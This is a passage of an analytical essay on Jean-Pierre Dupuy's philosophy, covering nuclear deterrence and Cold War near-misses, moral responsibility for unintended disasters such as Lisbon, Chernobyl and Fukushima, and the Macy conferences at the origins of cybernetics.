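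McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to presidents Kennedy and Johnson, tried to explain deterrence without relying on an intention to use nuclear weapons. In 1983 he used the term "existential deterrence" for the view that these weapons deter by existing, whatever anyone says about using them. David Lewis, the philosopher who analysed backtracking counterfactuals, defended a version of this view. "It is our military capacities that matter, not our intentions," he wrote in a passage Dupuy quotes. Lewis counted war plans among these capacities, even when a country does not intend to follow them. Similarly, a zoo visitor who finds the tiger's cage open is afraid without first considering what the tiger intends.

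But a capacity frightens people only if there is some chance it will be used. Once Bundy and Lewis allow for that chance, their view is close to Schelling's, except that no leader has to raise the risk on purpose.

### Why the accident has to stay

Dupuy thinks the paradoxes of deterrence arise in occurring time and vanish in projected time, but his first step seems to make matters worse. Suppose the future is fixed and both countries foresee it, as Peter and Mary did. If A were going to attack and B were going to retaliate, A would have foreseen this and held back, so that future is impossible. An attack can then lead only to B's surrender, which is worth 1 to A, so A attacks. Perfect prediction gives the same bad result as backward induction.

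Dupuy argues that perfect deterrence would stop working, since neither side would have a war to fear. As in his other prophecies of doom, the catastrophe must remain in the future as an accident, with the small weight ε.

Near-accidents then help nuclear weapons deter by showing people a war that almost happened, much as visible punishments help courts deter crime. Dupuy finds support in Bernard Brodie, an early theorist of MAD, who thought deterrence worked well partly because of "the lurking fear that in some massive confrontation crisis it may fail". Brodie added that in such circumstances "one does not tempt fate".

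Brodie's remark is just as easy to read as Schelling would, as a comment on an ordinary risk. The two readings differ over how much danger deterrence needs. Schelling's implies that a risk below some threshold will not stop an attacker who wants something badly enough, while Dupuy's holds that any weight above zero is enough to keep the catastrophe part of the future. India and Pakistan fought a limited war at Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, which suggests that governments do weigh the size of the danger and accept it when they think it is small enough.

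Dupuy also describes nuclear peace in René Girard's terms, as a new form of the sacred. *Nuclear Peace as the Mock Version of the Gospel*, in Church Life Journal, explains that the same destructive power threatens people and protects them, as a god does. But Girard held that sacred mechanisms work only while people misunderstand them, and everybody knows that humans built the bombs. Similarly, treating war as destiny may not work for a general who understands why he is supposed to do so.

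A leader who believes war is fated may also wrongly conclude that he should strike first. Dupuy recognises this danger. He calls a pre-emptive strike "retaliation in advance", because it answers an attack that has not happened, and he relies on each side's fear of the reply to prevent it. That fear is weakest in a country that thinks it can destroy most of the enemy's missiles on the ground, so believing that war is fated could easily lead such a country to start one.

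### Three near-misses

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the US Navy dropped depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to make it surface. According to Nautilus, two of the submarine's senior officers thought a full attack was under way and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at an American aircraft carrier. A third, Vasily Arkhipov, refused, and B-59 surfaced safely. He had a say only because he was the flotilla's chief of staff and happened to be on that boat.

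On 9 November 1979, screens at the headquarters of North American air defence showed a huge Soviet missile attack. Somebody had run a training exercise on the live system. Within minutes, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the false alarm.

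The 1979 error supports Dupuy's account quite well. Newspapers reported it at once, and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter about how dangerous it had been. The other two incidents don't support it, because the public learned about Petrov only in the 1990s and about Arkhipov's refusal in 2002, so neither could have reminded the public of the danger during the Cold War.

Petrov's decision also raises a problem for a rule Dupuy draws from such cases, that people must treat every alert "as though" it were true. The rule is reasonable for governments looking back on a false alarm, which should be as worried as if the missiles had been real and should repair the system. But it is terrible advice for an officer in a bunker, since Petrov helped to prevent a disaster by deciding that the alert was false.

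### Luck or prudence?

The film-maker Errol Morris asked Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary in 1962, what had protected humanity during the Cold War. McNamara replied, "We lucked out," as Dupuy (2017) recounts in *Nuclear Strategy*. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who advised Kennedy, likewise attributed the outcome of the Cuban missile crisis to "plain dumb luck".

The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas has built a research programme on this remark. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020), he defined nuclear luck, which he thought scholars had neglected although leaders had long acknowledged it. He and three colleagues had earlier collected cases of near nuclear use for a Chatham House report, *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014). Weiner (2023) uses Pelopidas's argument to challenge the usual account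 of such cases, in which safeguards work, calm people make the right decisions and deterrence "fails safe". If luck explains the escapes, they are not evidence that anyone was in control. Pelopidas warns in *The unbearable lightness of luck* that overconfidence in this control is itself dangerous, and he finds it particularly strong in France.

Other scholars credit prudence. The economist Jacob Viner predicted in November 1945 that knowing war might turn nuclear could make statesmen "determined to avoid war", as *Just Like Yesterday* (2023) recalls. d'Ambruoso (2021), in *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution*, argues that he was broadly right. Very different governments, in very different periods, have refrained from using the bomb. Crises have frightened those involved, and their fear of losing control of events has helped them keep it. Governments have also set up hotlines and sought détente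 in response. But this prudence had limits. According to *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, both Cold War alliances spent enormous sums preparing for a conventional attack because neither expected the other to be restrained.

The absence of nuclear war so far cannot settle the dispute on its own. If the chance of nuclear war had been 5% every year since the Soviet Union first tested a bomb in 1949, the chance of avoiding it for 77 years would have been about 2%. At 1% a year it would have been about 46%, and at 0.1% about 93%. The record is therefore strong evidence against the highest estimates, but it does little to distinguish a moderate risk from a very small one. Near-misses provide some further evidence. Hellman, a cryptographer who has studied nuclear risk, compares them to a coin that teeters on its edge before it falls. He admits that crises are harder to assess than a cooling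 pump in a power station, which either works or doesn't.

Luck and prudence also overlapped on B-59, where Arkhipov's presence was lucky and his refusal was prudent. However careful Kennedy and Khrushchev became, they could not control what three tired officers did aboard the submarine. Katzenstein (2025), in *The Missiles of 1962*, similarly describes both leaders who manipulated risk while afraid and military organizations that could malfunction at many levels.

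Dupuy agrees with Pelopidas up to a point. He doubts that deterrence kept the peace, because governments have seldom practised it in its pure form, and he thinks nuclear weapons have made a first strike more likely. His theory explains how deterrence could work, not what happened after 1945. But he objects that "luck" is a weak explanation, since it is unclear whether chance caused the incidents or ended them. He expects that luck will one day "grow tired of the coin always coming up heads". Taken literally, this is the gambler's fallacy, because past tosses don't affect the next one. His worry makes better sense if he means that risk accumulates over time, as it does for the town that faces the same risk of flooding every year.

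### Is it wrong to intend a massacre in order to prevent one?

In Dupuy's example, threatening North Korea is the only way to keep the peace. Someone who judges actions by their consequences will conclude that it is right to form the intention to kill a million North Koreans, even though killing them would be wrong. The two judgments conflict only if it is wrong to intend whatever it would be wrong to do. Most people accept this principle in ordinary cases. For example, a man who plans a murder has done something wrong even if his victim moves abroad before he can commit it.

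Kavka made an exception for a conditional intention formed solely to prevent its condition from arising. The murderer wants his victim dead, while the president wants never to be in a position to retaliate. French doctrine depends on the same distinction. France is prepared to kill up to sixty million citizens of a country that attacks its vital interests, and says it forms this intention so that it will never have to act on it. Dupuy replies that calling such an intention self-defeating names the mystery without explaining it.

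The American theologian Paul Ramsey imagined a holiday weekend on which nobody dies on the roads because every driver has found a baby tied to his front bumper. No driver means to hurt a baby, and the method saves lives, but it still seems wrong to use babies this way. If so, existential deterrence does not escape the moral problem by doing without intentions, because it still puts millions of civilians at risk to prevent war.

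Dupuy himself judges deterrence more severely, arguing that possessing nuclear weapons is a moral abomination even if they deter. In projected time, he argues, there is no difference between what a country can do and what it does, so a nuclear power with the means to kill a billion people has "already, as it were, killed them". His metaphysics can show that deterrence is rational only if he also accepts this moral conclusion.

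The argument seems to support the opposite conclusion equally well. If the war never comes, then in projected time it was never possible, and the weapons never threatened anybody. Dupuy can answer that the war is in the future as an accident, but then the guilt should presumably be weighted by ε too. More basically, he recommends projected time because it is useful, and a useful way of picturing the future cannot by itself make anyone guilty of a billion deaths.

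Ordinary probability gives a simpler reason to condemn the weapons. A 1% annual chance of a war that kills a billion people amounts to ten million expected deaths a year, and most of the people who would die never agreed to the risk. Defenders of deterrence have to show that the weapons prevent even greater losses. That is very hard to show, but it is at least a claim about what would happen without the weapons.

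### The Doomsday Clock

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine founded by researchers who had worked on the first atomic bombs, has used a clock since 1947 to show how near it thinks the world is to catastrophe. Midnight stands for the end of civilization. The artist Martyl Langsdorf originally put the hands at seven minutes to midnight because it looked good. Defilippi's *L'Horloge de la fin du monde* (2021) traces their later movements, from two minutes to midnight in 1953, after American and Soviet thermonuclear tests, to seventeen in 1991, when the two countries signed a treaty reducing strategic arms. The magazine now also considers climate change, biological threats and disruptive technologies.

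On 27 January 2026 the magazine's Science and Security Board set the clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. In its statement, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026), the board complained that Russia, China, the United States and other countries had ignored the previous year's warning and become more aggressive.

Defilippi argues that the clock is a successful example of enlightened doomsaying. It gives people an image they can grasp immediately, which is meant to help them believe in a danger they already know about. It combines expert judgment with fear in order to "frighten men into rationality", as the magazine's co-founder Eugene Rabinowitch put it. It also makes people look at the present from the standpoint of the end, as Anders's Noah did.

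The last comparison is only partly right. The clock's hands can move backwards, and the board's 2026 statement lists measures that could move them back, such as new talks on limiting arsenals. The statement is therefore a conditional warning in occurring time, whereas Dupuy's prophet would announce that midnight is going to strike, barring an accident.

Defilippi calls the clock successful mainly because it has adapted to new threats and combines reason and emotion. He leaves its cultural impact for others to study. Many people have copied the clock, including the artists who put a climate countdown on a Manhattan building in 2020, but this doesn't show that it changed anyone's behavior. Defilippi also fears a "despotic" catastrophism, in which governments use the countdown to justify sacrificing individual freedom for survival.

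The Doomsday Clock also doesn't follow danger very closely. According to notes from a class Dupuy taught at Stanford, the Cuban missile crisis was over before anyone could reset the clock. So on the day Arkhipov refused to fire, it stood at seven minutes to midnight, more than five minutes further away than it is now.

### After New START

New START, the only remaining treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, and no treaty has replaced it. The podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discusses a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. In October, Russia's deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said the two countries had no arms-control dialogue beyond occasional meetings at international events (Mironov,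 *В МИД не видят возможности для возобновления диалога с США о стратстабильности*, 2026). In December, Daryl Kimball wrote in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026) that President Trump had turned down President Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits, and that the American government wants a new agreement to include China.

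On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised talks on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Open Magazine's *'A nuclear war cannot be won'* (2026) notes that they set no target for cutting arsenals and no timetable for negotiations. Kimball calls the result useful but far too little. He considers it weaker than a 2022 statement in which the same three countries, with Britain and France, named a world without nuclear weapons as their goal. He wants all five to freeze the size of their nuclear forces while they negotiate.

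The United States is also planning Golden Dome, a missile defence system with interceptors in space, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists expects to fuel an arms race. Such a system would move the country away from the mutual vulnerability that pure deterrence requires.

Dupuy regrets the loss of the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, which the United States and Russia abandoned in 2019. He writes that the treaty was largely responsible for more than thirty years of peace in Europe. To say so, he has to suppose that there might have been a war without it, a possibility that projected time does not allow.

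## Who is to blame for a catastrophe that nobody intended?

Governments that keep nuclear weapons say they hope never to use them, so a nuclear war could kill a billion people without anyone having wanted it. In *A Short Treatise on the Metaphysics of Tsunamis*, written after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, Dupuy (2005) asks what happens to blame when nobody intended the harm. He at first said he had nothing to say about the tsunami, because his doctrine concerned only disasters for which people are directly or indirectly responsible, according to *“Mourning for the Future”, or the Cartography of Apocalypse*, Afanasov's (2020) review of the Russian edition. Dupuy's book is about how hard it is to separate such disasters from natural ones.

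### The houses of Lisbon

On 1 November 1755 an earthquake, a tsunami and fires destroyed much of Lisbon. It was All Saints' Day, and many people died in church. *Paths of Providence* puts the death toll at 10,000 to 15,000, but the first figure that reached Voltaire was 100,000, according to PRISMA's *Poème sur le désastre de Lisbonne*.

Christians had long asked why a good and all-powerful God allows suffering, and philosophers call an answer that defends God a theodicy. Dupuy (2011) starts with Augustine in *Un paradis habité par des meurtriers sans méchanceté*, a lecture he gave in Tokyo three months after the Fukushima nuclear accident. Augustine held that God did not want people to do wrong but had to permit it, because he had made them free. The Calvinist Pierre Bayle replied that nothing is easier than to ruin your enemies with a gift. In 1710 Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz defended God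 by arguing that God could have created any of infinitely many worlds and chose the best. Even the best world contains some evil, he said, because without it the whole would have been worse. People mistake this evil for a flaw because they see only a small part of the world, much as someone who knew nothing about medicine might think a surgeon was attacking his patient.

Voltaire thought the Lisbon earthquake made this answer absurd. "What a game of chance human life is!" he wrote when he heard the news. His *Poem on the Lisbon Disaster*, published in March 1756, attacked the idea that "all is good". Dupuy reads the poem as a demand that people accept pure chance and stop looking for a reason.

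Jean-Jacques Rousseau answered in a letter that August. He pointed out that nature had not assembled twenty thousand houses of six or seven storeys in Lisbon. If the inhabitants had lived further apart in lighter houses, there would have been much less damage, or perhaps none. They would have fled at the first tremor. Instead, some went back for their clothes, papers or money, and died. Six years later, in *Émile*, he drew the general conclusion: "Man, look no further for the author of evil: you are that author."

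Philosophers distinguish natural evil, such as suffering from earthquakes and disease, from moral evil, the wrong that people do. Rousseau treated much of the suffering in the Lisbon earthquake as moral evil. He blamed a society that crowds people together and teaches them to value their belongings more than their lives, rather than any particular builder. Dupuy says Rousseau put humanity in God's place, so that humanity now has to justify itself. Following the philosopher Vladimir Jankélévitch, Dupuy calls this justification an "anthropodicy".

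Rousseau meant to defend God, not push him aside. If people had built the dangerous houses, God was not to blame for the deaths of those inside. *Rousseau versus Voltaire on Optimism* describes his letter as a defence of optimism. Gourevitch (2000) notes in *Rousseau on Providence* that Immanuel Kant thought that after Newton and Rousseau "God is justified".

The philosopher Susan Neiman gives a different reading of Lisbon in *Evil in Modern Thought* (2002), a history that Dupuy cites. According to The New Republic, she argues that the earthquake led people to separate natural from moral evil. Until then a preacher could call an earthquake a punishment for sin, and so both kinds of evil at once. Dupuy emphasizes that Rousseau turned natural disasters into human ones. Neiman emphasizes that people stopped looking for a moral purpose in earthquakes and were left to worry about "the evils for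 which we are responsible", a phrase from her summary of Rousseau quoted in First Things' *The Conundrum of Evil*. The two readings fit together fairly well, since people who no longer ask which sins an earthquake punished can start asking who approved six-storey buildings. The New Republic's reviewer doubts, however, that anyone can date such changes in thought so exactly.

### Is any disaster still natural?

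Dupuy thinks Rousseau has won the argument that people are to blame for natural disasters. On 2 September 2005, four days after Hurricane Katrina struck the American Gulf coast, a New York Times editorial called it "the man-made disaster". Dupuy (2005), in *Existe-t-il encore des catastrophes naturelles ?*, found the same reaction to the previous year's tsunami. In his Tokyo lecture he accepted that there were good reasons for this reaction. Builders, fish farmers and the tourist trade had destroyed coral reefs and mangroves in Thailand that would have slowed the wave. In New Orleans, officials had neglected the flood defences for years, and some of Louisiana's National Guard were in Iraq.

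Specialists now often distinguish a hazard, such as an earthquake, from people's vulnerability to it. The same earthquake may kill nobody in a desert and thousands in a badly built town, so a mayor who can't stop earthquakes can still reduce the deaths by enforcing a building code. This distinction puts Rousseau's argument into practice, and it has probably saved many lives.

But Dupuy calls it a slippery slope, because if people cause all their own suffering, then every evil is a problem for them to solve. Rousseau made an exception for death, but Dupuy points out that some of Rousseau's successors don't. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that about 100,000 people die of age-related causes every day, and asked why the world would mobilize against a tsunami that killed as many but resigns itself to ageing. Dupuy regards the ambition to abolish death as pride. That ambition doesn't follow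 from Rousseau's letter, though, because someone can hold a city responsible for its houses without thinking that people can or should abolish death.

### Murderers without wickedness

Dupuy argues that in the twentieth century people began to do the opposite of what Rousseau had done and described crimes as if they were natural disasters. In 1958 Günther Anders went to Japan for a congress against nuclear weapons and talked to survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He was astonished that they never mentioned the culprits and showed no resentment. He wrote in his diary that they spoke of the bombing as if it had been an earthquake, an asteroid or a tsunami. Dupuy sees the same temptation in calling the murder of Europe's Jews the Shoah, a Hebrew word he translates as a natural disaster, in particular a tidal wave.

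That translation is too narrow, because the word can mean any catastrophe or ruin. Using it also didn't stop Israel from looking for culprits. In 1961 a court in Jerusalem tried Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who had organized the deportation of Jews to the death camps. The philosopher Hannah Arendt reported on the trial and was struck by how ordinary he seemed. She thought he had cared about his career and the transports, and had never really pictured what happened to the people on them. She called this thoughtlessness, by which she meant an inability to see anything from another person's point of view, not stupidity.

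Anders, who had once been married to Arendt, thought that everyone shares this defect when their power to act outgrows their imagination. Most people can imagine killing one person, and the thought horrifies them. Nobody can imagine killing a hundred thousand, and the men who destroyed Hiroshima did not have to imagine it. Physicists worked on a chain reaction, planners compared targets, and a crew flew a plane and released a bomb. As the harm grows, it requires less malice. A man usually has to be angry or cruel to stab his neighbour, but a bombardier only has to do his job well. Anders described the result as "a paradise inhabited by murderers without wickedness and victims without hatred".

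The historical evidence for this picture is mixed. In recordings from the 1950s, Eichmann told other Nazis in Argentina that he regretted not having killed more Jews. This suggests that Arendt was wrong about him, though not necessarily about the clerks and railwaymen he relied on. Not all the survivors of the atomic bombings were silent. Five sued the Japanese government in 1955, and in 1963 a Tokyo court ruled that the bombings had violated international law, though it awarded them nothing. The American occupation censored writing about the bomb, which may explain some of the silence. Royer (2013), in *Quinze thèses sur le nucléaire*, calls Hiroshima a crime against humanity that the victors' version of history concealed.

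Malice also differs from intention. Afanasov quotes a thought experiment that Dupuy takes from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. Suppose that early in 1945 the Allies had decided to force a German surrender, and so spare many soldiers, by killing hundreds of thousands of civilians in two cities in the Ruhr. Anscombe asks how this would have differed morally from what the Nazis did in Poland, and from Hiroshima. The planners might have hated nobody and sincerely wanted to shorten the war, but they would still have intended to kill the civilians, because the plan worked only if the civilians died. Dupuy is inconsistent on this point. He says in Tokyo that the evil of Hiroshima came from an intention to do evil, but a page later he describes it using Anders's phrase about murderers without wickedness.

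Arendt did not think that a lack of malice made Eichmann less guilty, and she agreed that he should hang. According to *Evil in Modern Thought*, The Wilson Quarterly's review of Neiman's book, Neiman places Arendt in a tradition that began with Rousseau and holds that morality requires people to make evil intelligible. A rival tradition, from Voltaire to the Auschwitz survivor Jean Améry, holds that morality forbids it. On Neiman's reading, Arendt was continuing Rousseau's work by explaining how an official came to do such things. This reading fits Arendt's book on Eichmann better than Dupuy's story of a reversal does, because she was explaining the crime in order to judge the man.

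### Deaths that nobody can name

Dupuy's example of harm without a visible author is the radiation from the Chernobyl reactor, which exploded in April 1986. Serious estimates of the deaths range from about 40 to 400,000. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and the governments of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus, estimated 4,000. It used a model in which the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose, with no safe minimum, but applied it only to the 600,000 or so people who had received the most radiation. Dupuy points out that the model would have predicted tens of thousands of deaths if the Forum had also applied it to the millions who received small doses.

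Suppose a cloud of radiation raises the chance of dying of cancer from 20% to 20.1% for five million people. About a million of them would have died of cancer anyway, and the radiation kills roughly 5,000 more. No doctor can tell which deaths the radiation caused, and differences in smoking between regions could easily hide the increase in the statistics. Dupuy accuses the experts of concluding that there are no victims because they can't identify them.

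Dupuy relies on the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) listed several mistakes in what he called moral mathematics. One is to ignore effects because they are too small to notice, even when they fall on a huge number of people. Dupuy compares this with an election. No single vote changes the result unless it is a tie or nearly so, yet the votes together decide it. People get round this paradox by saying that "the French people" chose. Dupuy thinks it is just as legitimate to say that the Chernobyl catastrophe is responsible for tens of thousands of deaths.

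Dupuy's complaint about the experts' inconsistency is fair, but whether to count these deaths is only partly the ethical choice he says it is. If small doses turned out to be harmless, there would be no such deaths to count. The comparison with voting doesn't fit Chernobyl very well either. Millions of voters produce an election result, whereas a fairly small number of people designed and ran the reactor, even though its victims were anonymous.

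### How fast is a car?

Many anonymous people together cause traffic, which was a favourite subject of Ivan Illich. In *Energy and Equity* (1974) he estimated that a typical American man spent 1,600 hours a year on his car, including driving it, parking it and earning the money to pay for it. He travelled 7,500 miles a year, so his average speed over all those hours was less than five miles an hour, not much faster than walking.

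If you drive at an average speed *v*, pay *k* for each kilometre and earn *w* an hour, each kilometre takes 1/*v* hours of driving and *k*/*w* hours of work, so your true speed is 1 ÷ (1/*v* + *k*/*w*). Someone who drives at 40 km/h, pays €0.40 a kilometre and takes home €12 an hour has a true speed of about 17 km/h, roughly that of a bicycle. A faster road would not help her much, because even if the driving took no time, her true speed could not exceed *w*/*k*, or 30 km/h. A driver who takes home €30 an hour has a true speed of about 26 km/h, so the result depends heavily on income.

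Illich also claimed that beyond a certain threshold, an institution starts to defeat its own purpose, which he called counterproductivity. The first few cars in a town save their owners time. Once most families have one, the grocer moves to a cheaper site on the ring road, the bus company loses its passengers, and people need a car to buy the food they used to fetch on foot. People now travel much further and may have less time to spare. Each family had a good reason to buy its car, and none of them wanted this result, but each has to live with it as something outside its control.

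Illich concluded that wicked people are now less of a threat than what Dupuy calls the "industrialists of good". Dupuy applies this to Fukushima, where he thinks the harm came from good intentions. He adds that people have always had to live with actions that turned against them as if they were alien powers. He suspects that religion, tragedy and politics all arose to keep such processes within limits. He thinks people can now start these processes in nature as well, and that tomorrow's droughts and cyclones will therefore be unexpected products of human action.

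### The search for a culprit

Dupuy takes his theory of how religion kept violence within limits from René Girard. In Girard's account, people who imitate one another's desires become rivals, and then imitate one another's blows. The fighting spreads until the group turns on a single victim, whose death brings peace. The survivors conclude that the victim caused both the violence and the peace, and they begin to treat the victim as sacred. The sacred therefore "contains" violence in both senses of the French verb *contenir*, since it has violence in it and holds violence back. Schwager, a theologian close to Girard, explains in *Jean-Pierre Dupuy als möglicher Referenzautor* that Dupuy says the same of markets. He adds that Dupuy uses evil as an analytical concept as well as a moral one, because economists who explain everything by self-interest cannot account for people who destroy themselves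 out of envy.

Girard's theory gives us good reason to be suspicious when everyone agrees on a culprit. After a disaster, a frightened public may pick a foreigner, a minister or the engineer on the night shift, and feel better once he is gone, although nothing else has changed. But a scapegoat in Girard's sense is no guiltier than the people who kill him, so someone who knew about a danger and hid it is not a scapegoat, even if a crowd is shouting at him.

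### What the managers knew

Dupuy met this objection from opponents of nuclear power. In a 2006 book on Chernobyl he assumed that the officials in charge of nuclear energy were competent and honest, and French activists sent him death threats. In *A Paradise Inhabited by Murderers Deprived of Wickedness*, an English version of the Tokyo lecture, Dupuy (2021) replies that this assumption "maximizes the gravity of our present situation". A government could replace crooked officials with honest people, but that won't help if honest people run the same risks.

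Assuming that the officials are honest is a sensible way to test a system. An engineer checking whether a plant is safe should not suppose that only villains could wreck it. But Dupuy also says he would bet that the officials really are honest, and that claim needs evidence.

His two nuclear examples count against it. Tests in 1983 showed that lowering the control rods in a reactor of the Chernobyl type could briefly increase its power, and the designers had not corrected the fault by 1986. At Fukushima, the plant's owner, TEPCO, calculated in 2008 that a tsunami might reach 15.7 metres. The reactor buildings stood ten metres above the sea, but TEPCO's managers asked for further study and built no new defences. The commission that investigated the accident for the Japanese parliament called it "a profoundly manmade disaster". Many more people have contributed to climate change, but some of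 them knew more than others. Exxon's scientists forecast global warming quite accurately from the late 1970s, while the company publicly stressed the uncertainty for years afterwards.

None of these people needed to want a disaster. The law has long recognized degrees of fault between malice and innocence, such as recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk) and negligence (failing to notice a risk one should have noticed). Dupuy's phrase "murderers without wickedness" leaves these out. Yet he describes nuclear officials as having to treat ethical questions as separate and secondary, which sounds like an accusation of something close to negligence.

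The courts' difficulties partly support Dupuy. In March 2025 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former TEPCO executives because it was not satisfied that they could have foreseen such a tsunami. Large organizations spread knowledge and decisions among so many people that prosecutors may not find anyone who had enough of both. Dupuy is right that the next managers would have faced the same pressure to save money. But managers also face the threat of prosecution, and an executive who expects to answer for a flood in court will probably read a report about tsunamis more carefully.

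In his essay on doomsaying, Dupuy writes that "we are the sole cause of what will happen to us" and gives humanity an "absolute responsibility" to avoid destroying itself. But that "we" includes the head of an oil company and a farmer who has never owned a car. Arendt warned that where all are guilty, nobody is. A fairer division of blame would depend on what each person knew and could have changed. A commuter whose grocer has moved to the ring road can change very little. TEPCO's managers had the 2008 tsunami estimate for almost three years before the Fukushima disaster and could have moved the emergency generators uphill.

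## Did cognitive science begin with cybernetics?

Long before he wrote about catastrophe, Dupuy was studying processes that nobody directs. In the 1980s he began work on his history of cybernetics, whose 2009 English edition is titled *On the Origins of Cognitive Science*. Cognitive science is the joint study of the mind by psychologists, linguists, neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists. Its practitioners often date it from the 1950s, when the computer gave them a model of thinking. Dupuy argues that a small group of cyberneticians founded it in the 1940s, and that later cognitive scientists disowned them.

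### A torpedo with a purpose

During the Second World War the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of feedback. Arturo Rosenblueth, a Mexican physiologist and friend of Wiener's, set out the idea with Wiener and Bigelow in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943).

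"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" counts a torpedo that homes in on a ship as purposeful, but not a clock, which moves in an orderly way without heading for any final state. The torpedo picks up signals from its target, and the gap between its course and the target controls the steering. Engineers call this negative feedback because each correction works against the error.

Suppose the torpedo is 10 degrees off course and each correction removes half the error. The error falls to 5 degrees, then to 2.5. But if each correction is two and a half times the size of the error, the torpedo swings to 15 degrees off course on the other side, then to 22.5 degrees off on the original side, and it misses the ship. Rosenblueth and his colleagues saw the same growing swings in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water,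 his hand shakes more and more as it nears his mouth, and the water spills.

Scientists had long distrusted talk of purpose because it seemed to let a future event cause a present one. The torpedo avoids this problem because only signals that have already arrived can move its rudder. The anthropologist Margaret Mead later called the essay "the first great paper on cybernetics", according to Gaian Systems' *Organism and Artifact*.

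### Neurons that do logic

In the same year the psychiatrist Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, a logician of about twenty, published a theory of the brain, *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943). They assumed that a neuron either fires or doesn't. In their model, a neuron fires when a fixed number of exciting inputs are active at once, unless any inhibiting input is active. A signal takes one unit of time to cross each connection, and the wiring never changes.

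Suppose a neuron has two inputs, A and B, with 1 standing for firing and 0 for silence. If both inputs excite the neuron and its threshold is θ, it fires one step later whenever A + B ≥ θ. In the last column of the table, A excites the neuron, B inhibits it, and the threshold is 1.

| A | B | Threshold 1: "A or B" | Threshold 2: "A and B" | B inhibits: "A and not B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
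| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Larger nets can combine these operations. No single neuron of this kind can fire whenever exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is active and stay silent otherwise, but a net of three can. One neuron fires when A is active without B, another when B is active without A, and the third when either of the first two fires.

McCulloch and Pitts used a small net to explain an illusion. If something cold touches your skin for a moment, you feel heat, but if it stays there, you feel only cold. In their net, the neuron for cold fires when the cold receptor has been active for two steps running. The neuron for heat fires when the heat receptor is active, but also when the cold receptor has been active and then stops, so a brief cold touch produces a sensation of heat.

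They added that a net with a tape to write on could compute exactly what a Turing machine can. Alan Turing had described this imaginary machine in 1936 to define what it means to calculate by following rules. McCulloch and Pitts concluded that if the brain is such a net, the mind is no longer "more ghostly than a ghost". Piccinini (2004) points out that biophysicists were already doing mathematical work on networks of neurons by then. The paper was new in using logic and computation to explain how a network could think. Kay (2008), in *From Logical Neurons to Poetic Embodiments of Mind*, calls it a classic "often cited but seldom read", and its forbidding notation probably explains why so few people read it.

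### Ten conferences

The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, a medical charity, brought these ideas to a wider circle. Rosenblueth described the work on purposeful behavior at a small meeting the foundation held in May 1942 on hypnotism and conditioned reflexes. Mead later said she had been too absorbed to notice she had broken a tooth. According to the American Society for Cybernetics' *The Coalescence of Cybernetics*, McCulloch and the anthropologist Gregory Bateson pressed for a follow-up. Frank Fremont-Smith, the head of the foundation's medical office, arranged a conference for March 1946, chaired by McCulloch. Nine more followed, the last in April 1953.

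About twenty people formed the core group, among them Wiener, Pitts, Bateson, Mead and the mathematician John von Neumann. More than forty guests also came, most of them only once. Heinz von Foerster, newly arrived from Vienna, gave a paper on memory in 1949, and the group made him editor of its proceedings, supposedly so that he could practise his English. He thought the conference's title, "Circular Causal and Feedback Mechanisms in Biological and Social Systems", was too long, and suggested Wiener's new word "cybernetics". Wiener left the room to hide his tears, according to the American Society for Cybernetics' *The Macy Conferences*.

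The members argued for years about whether the brain is digital or analogue. McCulloch's neurons are digital, since they have only two states. The physiologist Ralph Gerard objected that the brain works more like an analogue device, in which quantities vary continuously. The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler thought that electrical fields in the brain cause people to perceive shapes as wholes, and Pitts and McCulloch told him he had no evidence. The psychoanalyst Lawrence Kubie kept presenting papers on neurosis, but Pitts could find no coherent theory in them. In 1951 the physicist Donald MacKay wanted to bring meaning into the theory of information, because Claude Shannon's version left out meaning.

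Max Delbrück, a geneticist whom von Neumann had hoped to recruit, found the 1948 meeting "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane". Wiener and von Neumann had both dropped out by 1951. McCulloch wrote *Summary of the Points of Agreement Reached in the Previous Nine Conferences* for the last conference. In it he said that the members' most notable agreement was that they had learned to know one another better and "to fight fair in our shirt sleeves". He also recorded a more substantial agreement, that what matters in feedback is information rather than energy. For example, a faint echo can steer a torpedo without supplying any of the energy that moves it.

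### The heirs

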